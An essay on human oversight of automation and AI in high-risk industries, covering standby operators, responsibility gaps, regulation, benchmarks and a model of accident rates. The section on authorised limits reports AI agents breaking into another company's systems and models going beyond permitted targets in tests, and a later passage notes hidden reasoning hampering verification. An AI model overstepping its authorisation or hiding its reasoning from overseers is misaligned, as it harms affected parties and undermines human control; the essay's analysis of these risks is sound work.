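*Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, from the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), reports that many offshore companies rely on people always being there to monitor an AI system and step in if it fails. Elisabeth Lootz, a principal engineer at Havtil, says that people have limited ability to do this without losing track of the situation, and that many digital projects fail to address excessive trust in automation. Havtil also finds that companies often assess each AI system separately, without considering how it will work alongside other systems and teams.

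This is the regulator's general impression from its 2025 work, without a count of companies. It also doesn't show that the monitoring has failed, because nobody had reported an AI incident to Havtil. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, since the industry had no criteria for reporting such incidents. ERA, the European Union's rail agency, similarly complains that many of the myths Bainbridge exposed persist in practice.

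The case for keeping people relied on their judgement in situations nobody had planned for, but a standby operator may not be able to supply that judgement. The pilots of Qantas 32 and the staff at Fukushima Daini had time to think, and they were doing the work themselves. A company can't assume that somebody who has watched a screen for months, and has three minutes to act, will show the same judgement.

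How serious this problem is depends largely on how much time the operator has. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, but are less effective when rushed. A slow leak in a tank may leave a standby operator an hour to call colleagues and study the readings. A fault that becomes dangerous within seconds leaves the operator no time to do anything useful, and Bainbridge says such a process needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one, and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable, she thinks the process shouldn't be built.

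### Remove the operator or give them real work

People who accept this criticism of standby operators draw opposite conclusions from it. Some would remove the person completely. An operator who can't take over in time may give managers false confidence, and designers may leave a hard problem to the operator instead of solving it. Without a human backup, designers would have to build a system that could deal with its own faults or stop safely. Waymo's taxis work roughly this way, since nobody on board has to grab the wheel.

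Air France 447 is a good example for this side. The plane temporarily lost some flight information, and the pilots' response put it into a stall. They needed to keep the plane steady for about a minute, which engineers could have programmed an automatic system to do by holding the nose angle and engine power.

An unreliable backup can still be better than none. Someone who recovers half of the dangerous faults prevents half of the accidents, unless they cause others by interfering when the machine is right. A company therefore has to compare the harm from bad interventions with the benefit of good ones, and show that the system will cope with faults its designers didn't foresee. The crews in the 13 other cases of unreliable speed readings did cope, so removing pilots because of flight 447 would also have meant losing whatever those crews contributed.

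Removing the operator is easiest to defend where the system can stop safely, and Bainbridge herself recommends automatic shutdown if it is simple and cheap. How many pilots to keep in an aircraft cockpit has become a separate dispute.

The other conclusion is to keep the person actively at work. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The 1951 report similarly recommended giving people active roles in air traffic control, because activity keeps them alert and aware of the situation. On this view, Air France 447 is a reason to have pilots fly by hand more often, including at altitudes where they normally don't.

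During this kind of practice, people will make some routine errors that the machine would have avoided, and production may be less efficient. Simulators avoid the danger, but an instructor can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends that training for extreme situations teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

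The work also has to be real. In one study Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. In another, people did better by hand on a simple task but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Help from a machine seems most useful when people are overloaded, so an automatic system that does everything on quiet days and stops working on busy ones provides help at the wrong times.

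A designer could also reverse the checking, so that the operator decides and the machine looks for dangerous results. Unless the steps must follow a fixed order, Bainbridge prefers checks on the effects of an action because they leave people free to choose their method. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) treats this variability in how people work as an asset that most common human factors remedies depend on. A company would have to tolerate operators doing the same job differently, which conflicts with the usual wish for everyone to follow the procedure.

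Either conclusion needs evidence about the whole operation, and there isn't much. In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on people working with AI in such industries and found that studies most often measured users' perceptions, trust and attitudes, which can be high even in a team that performs badly. The reviewers also say that developers should first justify why they need the AI system at all, and that its benefits must outweigh its risks, which is close to Antonsen's demand.

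Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together on hard cases, and assessing their joint performance separately when the AI does well, poorly or in between. Laws that call for human oversight don't usually require such a test. Testing standby operators in their first week would measure people who had just finished training and still remembered how to run the plant by hand. A company would learn more by repeating the test a year later, without warning, near the end of a quiet night shift.

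## The case for keeping people answerable for dangerous decisions

Some people hold that certain decisions need a responsible person, however well a machine makes them. Suppose a fire breaks out in a ship's engine room, and flooding the room with carbon dioxide will put it out but kill anyone still inside. An automatic system might weigh the fire against a missing crew member better than a tired captain would. But if it floods the room and the crew member dies, the family will want to know who decided that and why, and telling them that the system is right more often than captains are won't answer their question.

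Keeping people answerable also has practical benefits. People who expect to have to explain a death have a strong motive to prevent it, since they, unlike machines, can be shamed or imprisoned. Investigators can question them afterwards about what they knew.

### The responsibility gap

Who answers for a machine is usually clear enough. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) explains that people are ordinarily responsible for an action only if they have control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and an operator who uses it within that specification accepts responsibility for the result. If someone burns down their house while using a candle properly, they are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

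Matthias thinks this rule fails for machines that learn while in use. In one of his examples, a vehicle on Mars remembers which kinds of ground were easy to cross, chooses its own route and falls into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command that route. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle chose from experience it gathered after landing. Neither had enough control to deserve the blame, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. Machines that learn by trial and error must make some errors to learn, so a mistake doesn't prove that anyone built the machine badly.

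An expert could approve each decision and take responsibility for it. Matthias considers this for a program that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and objects that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to check it. That goes a little too far, since checking an answer can take much less time than finding one. But his objection is hard to refute when a company automates because people are too slow or too few.

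In high-risk industries, the size of the gap depends partly on whether the system keeps learning. An emergency shutdown system follows fixed rules, so the argument hardly applies to it. A company can also train a system, stop it from learning and test that version before installing it. The company's engineers still couldn't predict every response, but they would know that the system hadn't changed since the test.

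Even if a machine keeps changing, somebody decided to put it where it could kill people. For an offshore platform or an airliner, responsibility for that decision seems to be the main issue. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the maker of a self-adjusting lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point.

### Two conditions for control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define the kind of control that would prevent the gap. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. Critics worry that these weapons will kill the wrong people, that letting a machine decide who dies is wrong in principle, and that nobody will answer for war crimes. Better engineering could remove the first worry but not the second, and might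 do little for the third.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

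A program can give correct answers and still fail the tracking condition if it relies on the wrong feature. The program for recognising criminals, for example, learned to detect smiles. In the engine room, tracking would require the system to respond to the presence of a person, not to something that tends to accompany a person.

Tracing resembles the way people judge a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive properly at the moment of the crash but chose to drink beforehand. Someone can therefore be answerable for a decision even if they did not make it at the time, provided they understood what their earlier choice could lead to.

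The condition is demanding because the same person needs both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A software vendor and a plant manager could easily end up in the same position, each with half of what the condition requires, even if both acted honestly.

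Neither condition requires a person at the controls. Someone who presses a button when a light comes on is "in the loop" but may lack the information or options to change the outcome. But designers can sometimes keep a limited machine under control by changing its surroundings. Cars that can't deal safely with cyclists could drive in separate lanes, much as some mines keep crewed vehicles away from driverless trucks.

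The conditions leave a lot open, including how reliably a system must respond and whose reasons count. They also don't guarantee good behaviour. A company that deliberately set its system to put production before safety could meet both conditions, and it would then be clear whom to blame.

Johnsen and Park (2025) apply the idea to safety-critical operations in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*. They think it has to cover design, daily operation and learning from accidents. They observe that people can need ten minutes to see what is happening in a crisis, understand it and act correctly. If a fault becomes dangerous sooner than that, the responsible person probably has to decide in advance what the system should do.

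### Checking a decision nobody can follow

Antonsen raises a similar problem. Safety management normally requires people to check important decisions twice, and he argues that this need remains when a machine makes the decision. But it is hard to check a judgement without knowing its basis. If nobody can examine how a learning system interpreted a situation, he thinks using it breaches basic principles of accountability and redundancy (having a second safeguard in case the first fails). He calls this the transparency paradox and wants the industries to resolve it before they use AI for safety-critical decisions.

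Matthias attributes the difficulty partly to how neural networks store information. Engineers can read and correct the rules in a traditional expert system. A neural network spreads its information across the strengths of many connections, so he thought engineers could only run test cases and check the output. Researchers have since found ways to look inside such networks, but engineers still can't read one like a list of rules.

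People's reasoning is opaque too, and a captain's explanation may be partly a story she put together afterwards. But a colleague can ask her what she noticed, suggest another interpretation and see whether she changes her mind.

Opacity matters less where a second safeguard can work regardless of the reasons for a decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) describes Equinor's use of safety barriers that should be as independent of each other as practicable. A pressure limit with its own sensor and valve can stop a dangerous command from a person or a program, but no comparable limit can be set for the decision to evacuate a platform.

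### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

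- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

None of these rules requires a person to approve every decision. The rule closest to Antonsen's double-check covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the rule allows exceptions for policing and border control.

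These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Garrigues gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Ringstad and colleagues also doubt that the Act suits their industry, because it treats risk as a threat to social and human values, which differs from the risk of a fire or a blowout.

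The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows cars with no driver at all. Under the Act, a person at the controls of an authorised car that is driving itself is a "user-in-charge", and is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains that primary responsibility passes to the authorised self-driving entity, which may be the manufacturer. The immunity ends if the car has issued a demand to take over and the time allowed has run out. It also doesn't cover the person's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge could still face charges.

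If nobody is in a position to drive, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The operator must detect and respond to problems, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, and both the operator and the self-driving entity must be competent, financially sound and of good repute. Using a car with neither a driver nor a licensed operator is an offence under the Act, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

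Little of this was in operation in late 2026. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) reports that a permit scheme for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May. Much of the rest, apparently including the user-in-charge's immunity, still depended on further regulations. London's first robotaxi service started in September without using the new permits. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the law requires a human driver because the service's cars have private hire licences.

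The safety driver may make liability less clear. Under a 2018 Act, people injured by an insured car that was driving itself are entitled to compensation from the insurer without having to prove that anyone was negligent. But a car counts as driving itself only if nobody has to control or monitor it. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) concludes that this rule probably doesn't cover a car with a safety driver, whose job is to monitor it. An injured pedestrian might then have to prove that the driver or a company was at fault.

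### The person who takes the blame

A person beside the machine can also be blamed for its failures without having control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. She argues that the human in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

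A mine controller in charge of 25 trucks could easily end up in this position. If a truck hit a water cart, investigators would find the controller's actions in the log. They might never speak to the manager who hadn't arranged for anyone to relieve the controller during a long shift.

Elish's idea doesn't show how often this happens, and sometimes the nearest person really was careless. But blaming someone who had no real control is unfair, and it may make the next accident more likely, because an inquiry that examines only the operator's actions leaves the design and staffing unchanged.

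Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, took the objection further in 2022. He surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight and argued that people can't do the oversight required, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because a person will make the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong. A regulator could make the same mistake by accepting an unsafe control system because an operator will watch it, even though people monitor automation poorly. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

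Defenders of human responsibility can accept most of this and assign responsibility to people who had more control. Designers choose what the system responds to, companies choose where to use it, and managers decide how many people supervise it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators should check whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers must make such checks possible.

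California's treatment of Waymo shows how this can work. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 because a software problem could lead them into closed freeway construction zones. After further incidents, including three cars that drove into such a zone on 5 November, the state banned Waymo's cars from its freeways. With no driver to blame, the regulator acted against the company that could fix the problem, and it could restrict every car at once. But the recall hadn't kept the cars out of construction zones, so holding a company answerable doesn't guarantee that it will solve the problem.

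Responsibility can also get lost inside the company. A company can pay fines and lose permits, but each of its managers may have approved only a small part of the system. The tracing condition requires an individual who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it, and making a company liable doesn't guarantee that such a person exists. The company could appoint a senior manager to approve the conditions of use, but that manager would need an honest account of the system's limits and the power to withdraw the system. Otherwise, the manager would replace the operator as the person blamed for failures they couldn't control.

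### Does the responsible person have to be in the loop?

The demand for an answerable person mostly does not depend on how capable machines are. Even if machines acquired general judgement, the crew member's family would still want an explanation. Capability does matter for tracking, which requires a system to recognise the relevant facts. Tracing could become harder as machines improved, because fewer people might understand what the machines could do.

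The argument also does not usually require a person in the control loop. Suppose the automatic system made the right choice in 98 engine-room fires out of 100, and captains did so in 95. Leaving the decision to captains would cause three more wrong choices per hundred fires. The shipping company could avoid those errors and still keep someone answerable for the decisions by making a named manager responsible for installing the system and for the rules it follows. People who think it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies will reject this arrangement, but they then have to accept the extra errors or say how many would be too many.

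It makes sense to keep a person in the loop when that person has the time, information and authority to improve the result. This is a claim about performance that evidence can settle. If the captain has ten minutes and can find out who is missing, it may well be safer to let him or her decide. If the system has to act within seconds, whoever chose its settings effectively made the decision months earlier, and investigators should begin with that person.

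## Whether AI systems are still narrow

Even if machines became very capable, there would still be a demand for an answerable person, but Antonsen's main argument might no longer hold. He assumes that AI systems have only narrow capabilities, which was a fairly safe assumption in 2022. By late 2026, a single AI model could write software, review a contract and work out the rules of a game without being told them, so the assumption needs testing again.

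Part of the difficulty is that "general" can mean at least four things:

- breadth, or the range of different tasks a system can do;
- competence in unfamiliar situations, including ones its designers never tried;
- reliability, or how often it succeeds, even at tasks it has done before;
- verifiable behaviour, which means that people can establish in advance what it will do and where it will stop.

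A system can have some of these without the others. An emergency shutdown system is reliable and fairly easy to verify, but it does only one job. A good airline crew can do many jobs and cope with surprises, but crews sometimes fail at tasks they have trained for, as the TransAsia captain did when he shut down the working engine.

Suppose an AI system runs the control room of an offshore platform, and a gas alarm sounds while a contractor is welding. The system needs a broad range of skills to close valves, find out from the work permits who is in danger, and warn them by radio. If the gas is coming from a drain that the drawings show as sealed, the system also has to handle an unfamiliar situation. Succeeding four times out of five would not be good enough. The company also needs to know beforehand how the system will behave, because it can't rely on a series of real gas leaks to find out.

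Other safeguards can sometimes make up for a missing property. For example, an independent pressure limit can contain a system whose decisions nobody can predict. But a company that wants to remove the people who now make the decisions still needs all four properties, whether from the AI system or from other safeguards.

### Brittle perception

When Antonsen was writing, the usual evidence for narrowness was that AI systems failed when conditions changed slightly. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, calls this brittleness. Snow over part of a lane marking or a branch in front of a road sign could make a computer vision system fail even if it worked well in sunshine. Researchers made one program read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign by putting four black and white stickers on the stop sign.

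Cummings attributes the brittleness of AI systems to a lack of top-down reasoning, which uses experience to fill in missing information. A driver who sees a lane marking half covered by snow, for example, can infer where the rest must be. She argues that machine learning had only bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from individual pieces of sensor data. Such systems could do well at practised skills with little uncertainty, like staying in a lane, but not where a driver has to judge what several conflicting signs mean.

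In one of her examples, a tractor-trailer backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle. The truck's driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as another driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for this, and they collided. It also couldn't reverse, so better reasoning alone wouldn't have moved it out of the way.

Engineers usually respond to brittleness by collecting more examples. Cummings doubted that this was practical, because every new sensor or condition requires more data. Waymo's crash record suggests that the approach, combined with remote help, has worked better on city streets than she expected. Her article is still a good account of the systems Antonsen had in mind, but its claim that deep learning lacks any sense of causality is now hard to defend.

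### Learning an unfamiliar game

Evidence against it comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, uses to test AI systems. The player gets no instructions and has to try things, see what changes, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, tried the games first, and that people can solve all of them.

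At the launch in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way. On that harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long sessions.

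The choice of harness can therefore change the result greatly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made this point in July about an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. The low scores in spring probably understated what models could do then, so some of the rise since may come from better note-keeping.

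Even so, Astra's result is a serious problem for Antonsen's argument, which relies on the claim that people need fewer examples than machines because they can learn by trying something small. Astra learned this way in the games. With the second harness, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The human figure is the median among players who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up and probably makes people look better than they were. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure.

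Astra's notes also look like reasoning about causes. Astra recorded where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves had to come first, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. When researchers let it run its own code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs to deal with guards and moving patrols.

The games are much simpler than a damaged aircraft, though. Their rules are fixed, and the same action always has the same effect. They are turn-based, so nothing gets worse while the player thinks. A player can try a move to see what it does, whereas an operator who opens a valve out of curiosity may not be able to undo the result. The games therefore test learning by experiment, but not the judgement of which experiments are safe. The pilots of Aloha 243 needed that judgement when they found a safe speed by trying, because they had to choose trials that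 wouldn't kill everyone on board.

### How long a task can a model finish?

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise, so a 12-hour horizon refers to 12 hours of human work, which the model may do much faster.

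These horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts had been much too conservative. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone.

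METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

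A longer time horizon is good evidence that a model can keep making progress on a complicated job. But Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the tasks behind the graph come from software engineering, where a programmer can usually run the code, see the error and try again. Length is also a poor guide to difficulty in a cockpit. The pilots of Air France 447 needed to fly steadily for only about a minute, which would count as a very short task.

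METR's newer tasks include some that depend more on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that developers improve models by rewarding right answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder where success is vague or slow to confirm.

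That explanation is worrying for high-risk industries. A computer can check whether a program runs, but nobody can check quickly whether an operator was right to delay a shutdown by ten minutes. Even if the shutdown comes in time, an earlier one might have worked just as well. The results show that skill at coding isn't a good reason to expect sound judgement in a control room. They don't establish that a model would fail there, because designing AI tests is very different from running a plant, and some plant decisions are easier to check than a philosophical argument.

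### From half the time to nearly every time

A 50% success rate is a useful threshold for comparing models, but no operator of a high-risk plant would accept it. METR also publishes time horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, an OpenAI model released that year. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

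Those two figures allow a rough estimate of the time horizon at higher success rates. METR fits a logistic curve, on which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. For GPT-5, the odds are 4 to 1 at 25 minutes and even at 137 minutes, so they fall by a factor of about 1.8 with each doubling. The table extends that curve. Its last column assumes a newer model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same slope.

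| Success rate | Task length for GPT-5 | Task length for a model with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 40 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 7.3 hours |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 8.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds | 30 seconds |

The bottom rows go far beyond what METR measured, so they are an illustration rather than a forecast. The curve could well be wrong there, since a few faulty test tasks would distort a 99.9% figure. Still, on these assumptions, a model that succeeds at week-long tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than ten minutes.

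A 50% success rate could also mean that the model always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the others. That would be much safer than an even chance of success on every task, provided that a company could tell the two groups apart and use the model only for the first.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that AI agents' success depends a lot on the kind of work. It estimates how often they complete tasks from the company's own research without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the rate was thus only 11 percentage points lower for the longer tasks. Success rates varied much more between kinds of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 35% for launching it and 25% for writing the code that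 runs finished models.

Monitoring scored highest, and it is a job people do badly as standby operators. A general-purpose model might be able to take over some of it. But watching a training run differs from watching a reactor, and a 79% success rate would still leave about one case in five for someone else to handle.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures from real work should replace forecasts that extend METR's chart. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. He thinks benchmarks that a computer can mark favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones people meet at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar gap at the research group Epoch AI, which tried six models on tasks from its own work.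 None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Naam is right that these figures are closer to ordinary work than a benchmark is, but success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months.

People in safety-critical jobs aren't perfectly reliable either. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists typical values that engineers use in risk calculations for process plants. Engineers assume that an ordinary automatic control loop fails one time in 100 when the plant needs it, and that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in 10. A machine that took over responding to alarms would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to do better than engineers assume people do. A general-purpose model could plausibly meet that target, but its success rate on coding tasks can't show that it does.

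### Trials closer to the plant

PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. One failure in 25 may be tolerable when a worker can move the part to the right box, but it would be alarming for a robot that handled radioactive waste. Sorting parts is also a task that the factory can define in advance.

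Equinor tested a control-room assistant in a simulator and then dropped it. This was the failure of one product, and a newer model might do better. The test is still much more relevant to Antonsen's question than Astra's score on the games, because a simulator can include a platform's alarms, time pressure and people.

A good trial of a general-purpose model would combine faults that the model had never encountered together, such as a leaking valve and a sensor that wrongly shows it closed. The testers would need to record harmful actions as well as successes. Otherwise, a model that solved nine problems out of ten might look better than an operator who solved eight and called for help with the other two, even if the model's one failure destroyed the plant.

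### Staying within authorised limits

Reliability also includes doing only what has been authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra in none.

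That is a large improvement, but it did not carry over reliably to the next version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its scope and authorisation.

A broad model can break a limit in more ways than a narrow one. A shutdown system can close a valve at the wrong moment, but it can't log in to the maintenance system and cancel an inspection as the quickest way to meet a production target. The more things a model can do, the harder it is to list in advance everything it mustn't do. Engineers can limit the damage by giving the model access to very little equipment, but that also removes some of the breadth that made it attractive as a replacement for people.

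OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that testing can catch such problems before they reach customers. But the models also change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A plant operator could either keep using one version without later corrections or repeat its tests for each new version.

Cummings warns against skipping that step with an example from aviation. Boeing's 737 had been flying for over fifty years when the company added new control software for the 737 MAX, which authorities grounded after two fatal crashes. She rates the aircraft at level 9 on NASA's nine-level scale of technological maturity, and the new software at about level 5 or 6. She thinks people wrongly assumed that the new software was proven because the aircraft was. A company could make the same mistake by putting a new model into a control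 system with a long and excellent record.

ARC-AGI-3 illustrates another obstacle to verification. Astra did much better when it could keep both hidden reasoning and notes that evaluators could read than when it could keep only the notes. The two harnesses differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that hidden reasoning caused the gain. But it raises the possibility that a company will have to choose between a model's best performance and a version that people can check more easily. Antonsen's worry about checking a decision without knowing its basis is similar, and more capable models haven't removed it.

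### Has general AI arrived?

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks people may look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence. If he is right, the condition in Antonsen's argument no longer holds, and an industry can't justify keeping people in high-risk operations just by saying that only they can make sense of unfamiliar situations.

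People who agree with Brockman can also point to the speed of change. An offshore platform may operate for decades, so a company that designs one around the weaknesses of 2026 models may build living quarters and control rooms that it soon won't need. Experts, including Cotra, have already underestimated the pace. The speed of change is a good reason to design plants that can change, for example by leaving room for more automation. It's a weaker reason to remove people now, since a company can wait until it has tested an improvement before acting on it, but can't easily bring back an experienced crew.

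ARC Prize doesn't accept that Astra's score proves general intelligence, and says its own games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. On this reading, recent models have become much broader and have gained some competence in unfamiliar situations, but reliability and verification lag behind. High-risk industries depend heavily on both, so Antonsen's demand for a justification would stand.

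The evidence favours the second reading for now, but accepting it changes the argument. Antonsen could say that machines lacked the kind of intelligence the work required. Someone making the case in late 2026 has to argue instead that nobody has shown that machines can use that intelligence dependably in a plant or a cockpit. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't need a theory of intelligence, but it is also easier to overturn, because good enough test results would refute it.

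People don't meet this standard either, since nobody can read a pilot's mind or guarantee what a pilot will do. But airlines and regulators have decades of experience with how pilots fail, and they retest each pilot regularly. Pilots also differ from each other, whereas if a hundred control rooms used the same model, the same error could occur in all of them.

We may also learn little from the most capable models about the system a particular company wants to install. Bach and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI systems were typically specialised for one problem or task, and Wen described machine-learning controllers in the process industries as still being trialled because the reliability requirements were high. A vendor can't use Astra's results as evidence for a program that only predicts pump failures. If that program is meant to replace the operator's judgement as well, Antonsen's original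 objection applies to it unchanged.

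## How to calculate whether removing people makes an operation safer

A company that wants to replace its operators needs evidence about its own system in its own plant, and a way to combine that evidence. Accident statistics count the harm people cause, and researchers study pilots and controllers to look for the harm they prevent. A simple model, invented here for illustration, can combine both kinds of evidence.

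Accidents can begin in two ways. Whoever or whatever is in control may start one, as when a captain steers a sound ship onto rocks. Or a disturbance, such as a burst pipe, may become an accident because nothing stops it in time. Over a fixed amount of work, the expected totals are:

Accidents with people = h + t(1 − r)

Accidents without people = a + t(1 − s)

The letters have these meanings:

- h is the number of accidents that people start.
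- a is the number that the automation starts when it runs the operation alone.
- t is the number of disturbances.
- r is the share of disturbances that end in recovery when people are involved. It includes the work of any automatic safeguards they already have.
- s is the share that end in recovery without people.

Removing people makes accidents rarer only if h − a is greater than t(r − s), that is, if the accidents people no longer start outnumber the recoveries the operation loses.

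Suppose that in every million operations, people start 8 accidents. Another 1,000 disturbances occur, and people recover from 99.8% of them. The other two become accidents, for a total of 10. People therefore start 80% of the accidents, which is similar to the figure often quoted in aviation. Suppose also that automation would start only one accident per million operations. Whether it would be safer than people then depends on how well it recovers from disturbances.

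| | Accidents started by people or automation | Disturbances not stopped | Total accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| With people, 99.8% recovery | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Without people, 98% recovery | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Without people, 99.1% recovery | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Without people, 99.5% recovery | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A machine that recovers from 98% of disturbances would more than double the number of accidents. At 99.5%, it would cut them by 40%, even though it would still be worse at recovery than people are. The break-even point is 99.1%, where the machine misses nine disturbances for every two that people miss. Because people start so many accidents in this example, the machine can miss 4.5 times as many disturbances as they do without making accidents more common.

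People start 80% of the present accidents whichever machine the company buys, so the error share can't show whether removing them would help. An intervention count overstates the case for keeping people because it includes disturbances that a machine would also recover from. With people, the operation recovers from 998 disturbances per million operations, or about 125 for every accident that people start. The better machine would recover from 995 of the same disturbances, so people's advantage in recovery prevents three more accidents per million operations.

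The number of disturbances matters too. In each row of the next table, people start eight accidents and fail to stop two disturbances, and the automation would start one accident.

| Disturbances per million operations | Recovery with people | Recovery the machine needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.1% |
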